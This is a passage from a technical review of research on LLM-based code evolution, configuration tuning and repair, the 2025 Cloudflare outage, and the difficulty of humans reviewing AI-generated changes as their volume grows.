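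The edit format may contribute to the repetition, because a model that writes diffs can easily adjust one number at a time. On one contest problem, deleted lines brought back with different numbers made up 20% of the changed code when a model wrote diffs, and 2% when the same model rewrote the whole program. This is a single task, and a full rewrite risks accidental changes.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether successes could be repeated. For 36 moments when a search had found a new best program, they sent each saved prompt to a model ten more times. The resulting programs nearly always ran, almost never matched the original exactly, and reached a median of 76% of its score. They take this to mean that the prompt leads to much of the improvement, even though the exact program varies.

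The result is hard to interpret without the parent program's score. If the parent had already reached 75% of the new best score, a reply that reached 76% would have recovered almost none of the gain. The replays show that one prompt can produce many different texts, so repetition over a long search doesn't mean the model gives the same answer every time.

### Is a narrow search a worse search?

More variety doesn't necessarily lead to better results. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same simple search with 15 models on eight tasks, producing 72,000 candidates. They measured each candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier one. Average novelty had almost no relation to the final score. Novelty raised the chance of an improvement only when the search stayed close to solutions that were already good.

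On a task of finding a short route through 60 cities, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small Mistral-7B-Instruct had similar scores before the search began. During the search, Mistral's proposals stayed highly novel but improved little, while Gemini's became more alike and kept improving. How often a run set a new best score was the best predictor of its final score, but this is partly circular because a run that keeps setting new bests tends to finish higher. The models are old, and only two of the eight tasks involved evolving programs.

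These findings are compatible with those of Gurkan and colleagues, because a search can stay near a good program without repeating itself. A small, new change to a good program might improve it, but repeating an earlier program wastes an evaluation unless the evaluator is noisy. Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates before adding new candidates to the population.

The value of a higher pass rate therefore depends largely on how much computing each evaluation takes. If testing a candidate takes a fraction of a second, a random operator that fails nine times out of ten may still be worth using, and it will produce edits that a model wouldn't. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, and in that case a model's higher pass rate easily makes up for some lost variety. Random operators also can't practically make large coupled changes, such as rewriting a program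 around a new library.

### Archives, filters and mixed operators

Most search systems have a way to keep their programs varied, such as a MAP-Elites grid, islands, or a novelty filter like ShinkaEvolve's check for near-copies. *CUCo* (2026) describes a system that combines all three and uses the filter to stop the population from collapsing into near-identical programs.

These mechanisms don't stop models from re-adding deleted code. Pelleriti and colleagues found re-added lines in all four frameworks, including OpenEvolve, which has an archive in the style of MAP-Elites, and ShinkaEvolve, which has a novelty filter. One likely reason is that a novelty filter compares whole programs, so a program that restores one deleted line alongside several new ones can still pass. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest filters that track deletions, or prompts that list what earlier edits removed, but didn't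 test either idea.

There is also little evidence that more elaborate search methods produce better final results. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. The first method sends the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. The second generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran, and generates another batch. It uses the programs' scores only at the end, to pick the best one.

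Repeated prompting matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the batch method did so on six. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so chance could account for some of these results. They also compared whole systems, so the results don't show what an archive or a novelty filter contributes by itself. Still, if an archive, a filter and a preference for good parents were essential, a method without them should have clearly lost.

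The batch method had a better average rank than repeated prompting. Novikov and colleagues similarly found that AlphaEvolve did worse when it always started from the initial program. Building on earlier programs therefore seems to help, but the benefit of choosing them carefully is much less certain. Changing the problem made a bigger difference. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated one problem so that the search covered more possible solutions, all three methods improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482 (lower is better).

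Changing the prompt is an easier way to increase variety. Gurkan and colleagues recommend running a chain of mutations without selection before the real search, to find wording that keeps producing new programs. Their results partly support this, since the differences between prompts were consistent across 30 repeated chains. But they measured only variety, so their results don't show whether the more exploratory prompts also lead to better programs.

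Model and random edits can also be combined, using the model for edits that are likely to work and a random operator for variety. Wang, Hanna and Petke tried this in *Large Language Model based Code Completion is an Effective Genetic Improvement Mutation*, with an operator that hides part of the code and has a model fill it in. On four of five projects, the best speed-up found with this operator was larger than the best found with an operator that replaces code outright. Adding traditional random edits to it gave inconsistent results.

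## How do models propose configuration changes, and how are those checked?

The tuning edits that were common in the EvoTrace searches are configuration changes, even when the numbers are written into the code. Those numbers are settings for one program or one training run. Other settings control the performance of a large piece of software that somebody else wrote, such as a database, a compiler or a scheduler that assigns jobs to machines. A third kind of configuration is a declarative file, which describes an arrangement of a network, a set of permissions or a group of servers that other software then carries out.

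A benchmark can score a change of the first two kinds, so a model can search for good values much as it searches for good code. Declarative files rarely have a useful score, because a firewall rule, for example, either does what its owner wanted or doesn't.

### Numbers in a program or a training run

A language model can tune numeric settings the way it makes any other edit. People automated this kind of tuning long before language models, often with Bayesian optimisation, which suits problems where each trial takes a long time. After a few random trials, it fits a statistical model that predicts the score of untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries a setting that has a high predicted score, or one so uncertain that the true score might be high. It updates the statistical model with the result and repeats the process.

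Pelleriti and colleagues used this method to measure how much of an evolutionary search is only tuning. They took 36 programs from the middle of searches and had a language model pick out the numbers worth tuning and give a range for each. The median program had six such numbers. Software moved them into a block at the top of the program, and Bayesian optimisation then ran 24 evaluations, 8 random and 16 guided. The rest of the program stayed the same.

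Tuning improved 22 of the programs, left 8 unchanged and made 6 worse. For 15 programs, Pelleriti and colleagues also compared the tuned score with the final best score from the program's original search. The tuned score matched or beat the search's score in 13 cases. In the most extreme case, the search reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while the tuned intermediate program reached 0.886.

Tuning couldn't have replaced these searches entirely, because the search had already written the program that Bayesian optimisation tuned. But the later iterations seem to have been a slow way of choosing numbers. The comparison covers only mathematical problems, so it doesn't show what would happen on tasks where improvements depend more on new code.

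*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with classical optimisers on the same task. The comparison uses autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's project in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model. Each trial trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts new text, in bits per byte (lower is better). Software extracted 14 settings from the training script, such as the learning rates and the number of layers. Most of the nine methods could change only those settings, while one had a language model rewrite the script itself. Each method had 24 hours of training time, and Ferreira and colleagues ran each one three times from a starting score of about 0.991.

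| Method | What it can change | Average best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE (classical) | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | whole script | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES (classical) | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B alone | whole script | 0.9814 | 12% |
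| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B alone | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

The classical methods clearly beat language models that chose values for the 14 settings. Qwen3.5-27B did worse at this than random search and barely improved on the starting score. LLAMBO, another method based on a language model, ran out of memory in 48% of trials, almost as often as random search, even though the model was given information about which earlier trials had failed.

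Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding memory failures matters more than trying varied settings. Their results only partly support this, since the method with the fewest failures avoided them by staying close to where it started, and it came last. They also conclude that a model editing the script still falls short of the best classical method, but Claude Opus 4.6 tied with TPE, since the difference of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the variation between TPE's runs. The study covers a single task, and it may understate what models can do because the Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode off.

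Centaur, which did best, combines the two approaches. Its classical half, CMA-ES, tracks a central guess, a step size, and a table of which settings should change together, and it draws new settings at random around the guess. On 30% of trials, Centaur gives a language model this information, along with the best and most recent results. The model can replace the proposed settings, and it nearly always does. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143, and the model changed them to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. CMA-ES learns from every trial, including those where the model replaced its proposal.

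The model's share of the trials has to stay fairly small. When Qwen3.5-27B chose 80% of them, the score worsened to 0.9902, well behind CMA-ES alone, although this was an average of only two runs.

### Performance settings of a database

A large database system has hundreds of settings. One of the most important in MySQL is the size of the buffer pool, the memory that holds recently used data. The usual advice is to give it 70–80% of the machine's memory. The tuning system GPTuner has a language model collect such advice from manuals, then runs Bayesian optimisation within the suggested ranges. This works less well when the manual is vague. *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPTuner on 44 MySQL settings and found that it narrowed the default range for only 20 of them.

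Their own system, SysInsight, gets its knowledge from the database's source code instead:

1. Software traces each setting through the code to find the functions that it controls.
2. A language model reads those functions and writes a hypothesis, for example that a larger buffer pool will help if MySQL spends a lot of time looking for free memory.
3. SysInsight tests settings that fit the hypotheses on sample workloads and turns the patterns in the results into numerical rules. Under one rule, if the function that finds free memory takes more than 16% of the running time, the buffer pool should grow by between 16% and 50% of the machine's memory. Each rule has a confidence value, the share of past cases in which following it improved performance. For this rule it is 0.87.
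4. When a new workload arrives, SysInsight measures which functions are slowing it down and looks up the relevant settings, hypotheses and rules. A language model uses them to propose new values. SysInsight then runs the workload with those values and updates the confidence of the rules.

Zhang and colleagues gave each tuning system 20 attempts on each of three standard benchmarks. On average, SysInsight reached its best settings 7.11 times faster than GPTuner, and those settings performed 19.9% better. On one benchmark, SysInsight set the buffer pool to about half of the memory, well below the usual advice, which left more for other parts of the database. On two of the benchmarks, only one of its proposals did worse than the default settings, which matters if the trials run on a database in use.

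These gains are relative to MySQL's default settings. Companies often start from better ones, so Zhang and colleagues expect smaller improvements in practice. SysInsight also benefited from rules it had already mined from other workloads, and the analysis of the source code took about 49 hours. The 7.11 figure excludes that work, which only has to be done once per version of the database.

### Files that describe networks and infrastructure

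For declarative files, a model usually receives the existing files and a request in English, and writes a new section or a set of edits. A checker reads the result, and its error messages go back to the model as in an ordinary repair loop. In an early example, *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?* (2023), GPT-4 translated a router's configuration from Cisco's format to Juniper's. The translation typically contained several errors. Batfish, a tool that analyses router configurations, found invalid lines, and a script turned each problem into a new prompt. Other prompts pointed out components that were missing or had different values. According to a survey, *Large Language Model (LLM) for Telecommunications* (2024), the process took 20 automatic prompts.

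*An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) reports that 33.33% of the model's outputs had valid syntax without a syntax checker. With the checker's feedback, the model corrected 87.5% of the invalid outputs within five rounds, which would bring the valid share to about 92%. Yet when the system had only the syntax checker, none of its configurations were correct, because the model invented details about the network. Accuracy rose to 46.15% when the system also retrieved the relevant parts of the current configuration, and to 76.92% when the model first described those parts in plain English. These percentages would fit a test set of about a dozen cases, so the exact values mean little, but the gap between valid and correct configurations is large.

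Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, ran a much larger test called Cornetto. Companies keep their real configurations secret, so the researchers generated working networks of 20 to 754 devices and inserted one to eight faults. A model received the faulty configuration files and a list of symptoms, such as one router being unable to reach another, and replied with search-and-replace edits. Batfish then computed how the edited network would carry traffic.

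The best model, GPT-5.2, completely repaired 25.5% of the 231 networks. Claude 4.5 Opus repaired 24.3% and broke less. New breakages made up an average of 3.5% of all violated requirements, old and new, for Claude 4.5 Opus and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. Each model had one attempt, with a retry only if software couldn't read its reply. Protogeros and colleagues recommend feeding Batfish's findings back to the model, which seems sensible, but these results don't show how much it would help.

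### Why checking a configuration differs from checking code

A configuration file can be valid and still be wrong. Suppose someone wants to stop one computer from reaching a server, and a model adds the second of these lines to a firewall (in simplified syntax):

```
allow from any       to 10.0.0.5
deny  from 10.0.0.9  to 10.0.0.5
```

Many firewalls apply the first rule that matches. The first line already allows all traffic to the server, so the new line has no effect. Every address exists and every keyword is spelled correctly, and a syntax checker would accept the file. The rule would work if the lines were in the opposite order.

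Configuration also has few unit tests, because a firewall rule or a memory limit does nothing until other software reads it. Cornetto instead derives requirements from the correct version of each network, about 12,700 per network on average, such as which destinations each router can reach and which must stay blocked. Someone who asks a model for a new change has no correct version to derive requirements from, so they have to write down what the network should do.

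The effect of a setting also depends on its environment, including the workload. In *A Case for Agentic Tuning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the PostgreSQL setting for how slow random disk reads are assumed to be. The default, 4.0, dates from the era of spinning disks. On machines with solid-state disks, lowering it to 1.0 made a write-heavy workload 1.4 times as fast but a read-heavy one 24% slower. The one-line diff is the same in both cases and doesn't show which workload the database will have.

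Settings affect each other too. For example, PostgreSQL limits the memory for each sort and the number of connections. Values that are reasonable separately can use up all the memory when many connections sort at once. When Lin and colleagues ran GPTuner on PostgreSQL, between 19% and 32% of its trials, depending on the workload, crashed the database or badly slowed it down.

The last difficulty is noise, since a database can run a little faster or slower with identical settings. Suppose that repeated measurements have a standard deviation of 2%, and that someone tries 20 settings that make no difference. The best of the 20 will look about 3.7% better than the original, on average. A search that keeps the highest score will therefore select some settings because of lucky measurements and others because they are real improvements. Measuring the winner again, separately from the search, gives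 a fairer estimate. Lin and colleagues had a version of this problem when they screened pairs of PostgreSQL settings with a single run per combination, which overstated how strongly the settings affected each other by about a factor of two.

### Checks before a change goes live

Schema validation is the easiest check to automate. A schema lists the fields a file may contain and the type and range of each value, so a validator can reject a misspelled field or a negative number of servers. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) runs such checks in stages on templates for Amazon's cloud. One tool checks the general file format, another checks Amazon's template rules, and the last stage uses Amazon's own programming tools. The model receives either the name of the failed stage or the full error messages.

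A dry run lists what a new file would change without making the changes. This can reveal effects that the diff doesn't show. For instance, the list may show that renaming a database in a template would cause the software to delete the old database and create an empty one. Somebody still has to read the list and notice the problem. A dry run also doesn't show whether the new system will be fast enough or whether its parts can communicate.

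Another option is to test the change on a copy of the network. *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) sets up the target network in containers, which are small isolated environments on an ordinary computer. It applies the model's configuration, checks whether the devices connect to their neighbours and whether selected endpoints can reach each other, and sends the model a report. If the attempt fails, it cleans up and builds the network again. A copy like this has no real users, so problems that depend on real traffic may not appear.

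Network verifiers such as Batfish use configuration files to calculate where routers would forward traffic, without sending any. This lets them check a property for every possible packet instead of a few examples. Their answers depend on how accurately they model the routers, and Protogeros and colleagues note that such tools cover only some protocols and can get complicated behaviour wrong.

A verifier also needs a specification to check against. In *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (2025), a model writes a new firewall or routing rule from an English request, and Batfish checks it against a specification that the system also generates. As with generated tests, the specification can contain the same misreading of the request as the rule. A correct rule can also conflict with existing ones, as in the two lines above. The system therefore shows the user examples that the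 possible versions would treat differently and asks which behaviour they want. It's much easier to say whether one computer should reach one server than to read a long list of rules.

A second language model can compare a configuration file's meaning with the request or with an older version, but it is less reliable than an ordinary program's check. *INTA* (2025), which translates configurations between manufacturers' formats, uses an ordinary program to check syntax and a language model to check meaning. It treats the syntax report as sound but says the model's comments sometimes contain errors.

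### Staged rollout, rollback and the Cloudflare outage

Because so much depends on the live environment, operators often continue checking while they deploy. In a staged rollout, they apply a change to a small share of machines, watch for errors or slower responses, and extend it to more machines if nothing goes wrong. If something does, they return to the previous version (a rollback). This limits the damage from a bad change, but only if the monitoring measures what broke. A rollback also can't restore data that the change deleted unless there is a backup.

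An outage on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, shows how a small change can get past these protections. No language model is known to have written any part of the change. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see information about additional tables. Every few minutes, a query to that database produced a file listing the features, or traits of web requests, that a machine learning model uses to recognise bots. The query didn't specify which part of the database to look in, so once the extra tables were visible, it returned duplicate rows and the file more than doubled in size. The software that handles web traffic normally used about 60 features and had room for 200. It crashed when it read a file with more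 than 200, and visitors saw error pages.

Engineers were rolling out the permission change to one part of the database cluster at a time. This didn't contain the damage, because the feature file went to Cloudflare's whole network within minutes, whichever part of the cluster had run the query. The gradual rollout also made the problem harder to diagnose. The network received a good file or a bad one depending on which part ran the query, so it kept recovering and failing again. The engineers at first suspected an attack.

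An older version of the traffic software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. As a result, customers who blocked suspected bots turned away many real visitors. Monitoring that only counted crashes and error pages would have missed this failure.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but the engineers didn't focus on restoring an earlier version of the file until 13:37. They stopped generating new files at 14:24, checked that the old file worked, and had a correct one in place worldwide by 14:30. Cloudflare has since said it will check the configuration files it generates itself as strictly as files from users, and add more switches for turning off a feature across the whole network. A single check of the file's feature count against the limit of 200 before the file went out would have prevented this outage.

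## Why is a generated change hard to verify by reading it?

Anyone who read only the permission change behind the Cloudflare outage would have had little chance of predicting the outage, because the query that the change affected and the limit of 200 features were in other code. Missing context is one of several reasons a careful reader of a diff can still accept a wrong change. Some of these reasons apply to all code, while others matter more when a language model wrote it.

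### What Rice's theorem does and doesn't rule out

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no procedure can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every program. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Behaviour here means what a program returns for each input, if it returns anything. Facts about a program's text, such as the number of lines, don't count as behaviour and are easy to check.

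The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually finishes. If someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program computes parity, they could use it to find out whether any program P finishes on an input *x*. They would write a second program that runs P on *x*, ignores the result, and then returns the parity of its own input. This second program computes parity if P finishes, and never returns anything if P runs forever. Checking whether it computes parity would therefore settle whether P finishes, which contradicts Turing's result, so the checker can't exist. The same argument works for any property that a program lacks if it never returns anything. If such a program has the property, the argument applies to the absence of that property instead.

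The theorem rules out only a procedure that handles every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. A check that lacks one of these three properties can still be useful. For example, trying all 16 inputs of 4-Parity shows whether that one program is correct. Compilers for many languages prevent certain errors by rejecting some programs that would have run correctly. A reviewer can likewise reject a change that is too hard to follow, though some of the rejected changes will be correct.

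Lack of time usually limits verification long before Rice's theorem does. A function of two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them per second would take about 585 years. A reader can reason about many inputs at once, but only if they know what the code should do and what surrounds it. Rice's theorem applies to programs written by people and by models alike, so it can't be the reason a model's change might be harder to read than a colleague's.

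### Code outside the diff, and code that isn't there

Suppose someone asks a model to let customers delete invoices in a web application, and the model returns this addition:

```
+@app.post("/invoices/<int:invoice_id>/delete")
+def delete_invoice(invoice_id):
+    """Delete an invoice and return to the list."""
+    invoice = Invoice.query.get_or_404(invoice_id)
+    db.session.delete(invoice)
+    db.session.commit()
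+    return redirect("/invoices")
```

Every line does what it appears to do, but none checks that the invoice belongs to the logged-in customer, so one customer might be able to delete another's invoices by changing the number in the request. Whether this is a real fault depends on whether the rest of the application already checks ownership before it runs functions like this one, and the diff doesn't include that code. A reviewer also can't point to a wrong line, because the fault, if there is one, is a missing check.

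Reviewers often have to supply such context from memory. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, used software to search 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 GitHub repositories for the names of existing functions, files and other items outside the change. Of these comments, 6.5% named such an item. In one case, an agent had edited a function's documentation, and a reviewer recommended giving more prominence to another version of the function, which was in a file the pull request didn't touch.

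These references were more common in larger repositories. The odds that a comment contained one were 1.35 times as high for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, which would raise a share of 6.5% to about 8.6%. Farrag estimated the rate of accidental matches, which are more likely in a repository with more names, and found that it didn't explain the increase. Most of the rise seems to occur between small and mid-sized repositories. Human pull requests showed a similar pattern, so this difficulty isn't specific to models. The figures show that relevant code often lies outside the diff, but not how often reviewers overlook it, because a reviewer can't recommend a helper function they have never heard of.

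Research on code reuse also provides some evidence that reviewers miss omissions. Farrag cites a study by Huang and colleagues of crewAI, a Python project in which agents often ignored opportunities to reuse existing code. Reviewers nevertheless responded to the agents' contributions with more neutral or positive emotion than to human ones. A duplicated function can look fine in a diff, which shows the new copy but not the old one. The study covers only one project, and the argument that reviewers miss omissions currently rests more on logic than on measurement.

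### An author who can't explain the code

When a colleague's diff is unclear, the reviewer can ask why it was written that way. The colleague usually remembers which alternatives they considered and rejected, and the reviewer may know from experience which mistakes that colleague tends to make. A model can be prompted for an explanation too, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the code came about.

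*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports on design workshops run with JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. Seventeen practitioners listed 64 difficulties with reviewing multi-file changes written by models, sorted them into four groups, and voted on which groups were dangerous. The group about trust got 12 of the 17 votes. One complaint was that a model presents every part of a change with the same confidence, even when some parts are much more likely to be wrong. Reviewers then can't tell where to concentrate, and may feel they have to check every line closely.

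Heander and colleagues conclude that the central problem is deciding how much to trust each part of a change, though this depends partly on how they interpreted the workshop. When they sorted the difficulties into narrower topics, broken code came up 13 times, misunderstood intent 8 times, and lack of trust 5 times. They set the first two aside as problems to solve while the model is generating code. But reviewers still have to catch whatever broken code remains, so they need more than a better sense of where to look.

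The person who wrote the prompt knows what they wanted, but other reviewers may not. Seeing the prompt may help them, since it can serve as a rough specification. Without a specification, it can be impossible to tell whether even a tidy function is correct. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a small test in which models reviewed five functions whose correctness depended on specialist rules. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, while checks written from a specification caught all five bugs.

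### Code that looks right

A misleading variable name or an out-of-date comment suggests that the author was careless, so a reviewer may slow down and look for other mistakes. But models usually write tidy code whether or not the logic is right. The invoice function has clear names and a docstring, and it correctly handles invoices that don't exist, all of which could make a reviewer less suspicious.

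Many programmers believe this happens. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from the relevant ones written in 2025 and 2026. The paper used language models to label the claims in these documents and attach a quotation to each label. It then used the labels to build a theory of code review with 26 factors and 67 causal relationships between them.

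In this account, most factors affect a review through the reviewer's skill or how closely they read. A heavier workload leads reviewers to skim because they have less time and get tired. Polished code also leads them to skim, because it makes them less suspicious. Scepticism about AI makes them read more closely and find more faults, but it slows them down. Lost intent makes even a careful review less effective. The practitioners also describe a vicious circle, in which reviewers who skim changes understand the codebase less well and so become worse at reviewing later ones.

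The theory is a good list of things to test, but the documents contain opinions, which can be wrong even when they are popular. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that models may have written some of the documents. This concern is realistic, since Heander and colleagues discarded 54 of the 97 responses to a later survey because they appeared to be generated.

### Experiments with reviewers

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers are less careful, or more careful, when they think a model wrote the code. In the study, 32 practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines while a device tracked their eyes. Some sections had a label that named a fictional AI tool and showed the prompt. People had written all of the code, and different participants saw the same sections with and without the label,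 so differences in the code couldn't explain the results.

Participants spent longer looking at labelled sections, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, stayed about the same. In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they had judged both kinds of code by the same criteria, and 14 said they had used the prompt to guide their review.

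*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which 385 participants reviewed a change and accepted or rejected a proposed revision to it. The revision was correct for some participants and incorrect for others. The researchers also varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and there was no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity.

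These results count against the idea that people approve code without careful review simply because an AI wrote it. They don't test the worry about polish, because both experiments changed the code's label and not its style. The participants also had only a few reviews to do and knew that researchers were studying them, unlike someone with 30 pull requests to approve by the end of the week.

Neither experiment measured the share of planted faults that people catch in code a model actually wrote, which would be the most useful number. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in their files, but they told participants that they wouldn't assess performance, and they didn't measure how many faults each person found. Estimates of how well people review generated code therefore depend heavily on indirect evidence, such as how often reviewers leave comments.

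### What happens to review when output doubles

The clearest evidence about volume comes from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

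| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The first row shows an increase of 2.09 times among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. Not all of it is due to AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of AI's effect was an increase of 1.46 times.

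Across the company, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without a comment. By a rough estimate, the company merged or closed about 1.7 times as many pull requests with a written human comment as before, and about nine times as many that no person had reviewed. People therefore did more reviewing in total but covered a much smaller share of the code.

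The share of pull requests approved without a comment stayed at about 50%, while the share with comments fell by nearly half. An approval without a comment isn't necessarily careless, since a good change may need none. But if reviewers had read just as closely and found less to criticise, silent approvals should have risen to offset more of that fall.

Surveys and public repositories also show pressure on reviewers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of about 200 developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' code, and only 2% said that such code was generally not challenging to review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that human comments per thousand lines had fallen by about half since early 2024. The rate also fell on pull requests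 without visible AI use, which suggests that reviewers have less attention to give to any change, though some of those pull requests may contain AI code that left no trace. The rate would also fall if pull requests got longer while the number of comments on each stayed the same.

Findings differ on how much review AI-generated changes receive. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people's reviews of AI-generated code involved 11.8% more rounds of discussion than their reviews of human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than human ones. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take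 place.

Agarwal and colleagues also analysed public pull requests and found that the share of agent changes merged without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human level of about 14% by early 2026. But whether agent or human changes received more independent review depended on whether they counted the developer who had started the agent as a reviewer or as the author. Counting the developer as a reviewer makes oversight look stronger, although someone who checks the answer to their own request is likely to share its mistaken assumptions.

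### Do flat revert rates show that review held up?

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly. If reviewers at the company had started to miss many more serious faults, its developers should have had to undo more changes. He and colleagues also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%, so the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9% to 15%.

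The merge rate is a poor measure of review quality because reviewers help determine it, and a reviewer who approves everything produces a high rate. Reverts are better evidence, since they happen after the code is in use, but they only count faults that someone noticed, traced to a particular change and chose to undo. Developers often write a new fix instead, and others may work around a fault or not discover it for months. Reverts per developer rose by 1.4 times, but the total number of pull requests rose faster, so the share that were reverted fell.

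Follow-up fixes are similarly hard to interpret. At the usage levels of April 2026, developers were making an estimated 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. The extra fixes could be for bugs in new AI code or for old bugs that nobody previously had time to fix. He and colleagues found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, the developer responsible was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. That is mildly reassuring, but the data didn't show whether a fix touched the same files as the original change, and the test left out fixes by other people.

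Review may also never have prevented many reverts. Khojah and colleagues cite research by Beller and colleagues in which only about 15% of the changes prompted by code review affected how the software worked. The rest concerned things like structure and documentation. If that holds at this company, weaker review would mostly lead to code that is harder to understand and modify, which would not show up in a count of reverts.

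The flat rates are therefore decent evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, which is also how He and colleagues interpret them. They are equally consistent with human review having remained effective, automated reviewers having caught the extra faults, or the faults not having surfaced yet. The comment figures are more direct evidence about human review, and they suggest that it became less thorough.

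### Where reading works, and what could help

Despite these problems, checking a change is often easier than writing it. Someone who knows what 4-Parity should do can confirm the one-character repair in seconds, even if finding the bug took much longer. Rejecting a change is easier still, because one input with a wrong result is enough, while accepting it requires confidence that it handles every input that matters and that no necessary lines are missing. Reading is therefore most reliable when the change is small, its purpose is clear, and the reviewer knows the surrounding code.

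People seem to filter a lot of generated code rather than accept whatever a model writes. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a synthesis of other research, cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 sessions with coding agents. Only 44% of the agents' code survived into the users' commits, and users corrected, interrupted or otherwise pushed back in 44% of turns. The figures don't show whether users discarded the right code.

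Model-assisted code may not be unusually hard to understand, either. Borg (2025) describes a controlled experiment on how easily developers can extend code that someone else wrote with or without an AI assistant. According to He and colleagues, it found that the AI-assisted code was no harder to extend. Developers wrote that code with the assistant, so the result may not apply to a pull request that an agent wrote alone.

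Better tools might make reading more effective. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) cites an experiment by Hanam and colleagues with 11 practitioners and students, in which a tool showed reviewers how a change affected other parts of the program. Participants found more bugs and worked quickly. The sample is very small, but the tool addresses a weakness of diffs by showing relevant code that they leave out.

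Heander and colleagues designed a review tool with three levels. The first gives an overview, including a model's explanation of the change. The second shows which files carry the most risk, for instance because developers have rarely modified them. The third divides the change into the smallest pieces that can be applied without breaking the build or the tests. Of 43 practitioners who watched an animated demonstration, 63% expected the tool to reduce their effort. The practitioners rated the third level highest and the overview lowest, so they may have found it more useful to have the change broken up than explained.

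None of the survey's respondents used the tool, and about a third had taken part in the earlier workshops, so the result shows that the idea is appealing, not that it works. A model's explanation, like its answer to a reviewer's question, can sound convincing without being accurate. A risk score attached to existing lines wouldn't reveal the missing ownership check in the invoice function.

Reviewers may rely less on reading the code when they think a machine wrote it. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their attention from the code to its tests when the researchers presented patches as machine-generated. This shift makes sense only if the tests would fail on a wrong change.

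## What does a passing test suite establish about a change?

If every test passes, the changed program gave the expected result on each test input when the suite ran. How likely the change is to be correct depends on how often wrong changes pass the same tests and how many wrong changes the generator produces for each correct one. People can calculate exactly how often a given wrong change would pass for 4-Parity, but they mostly have to estimate it for real software.

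### Tests that should change and tests that shouldn't

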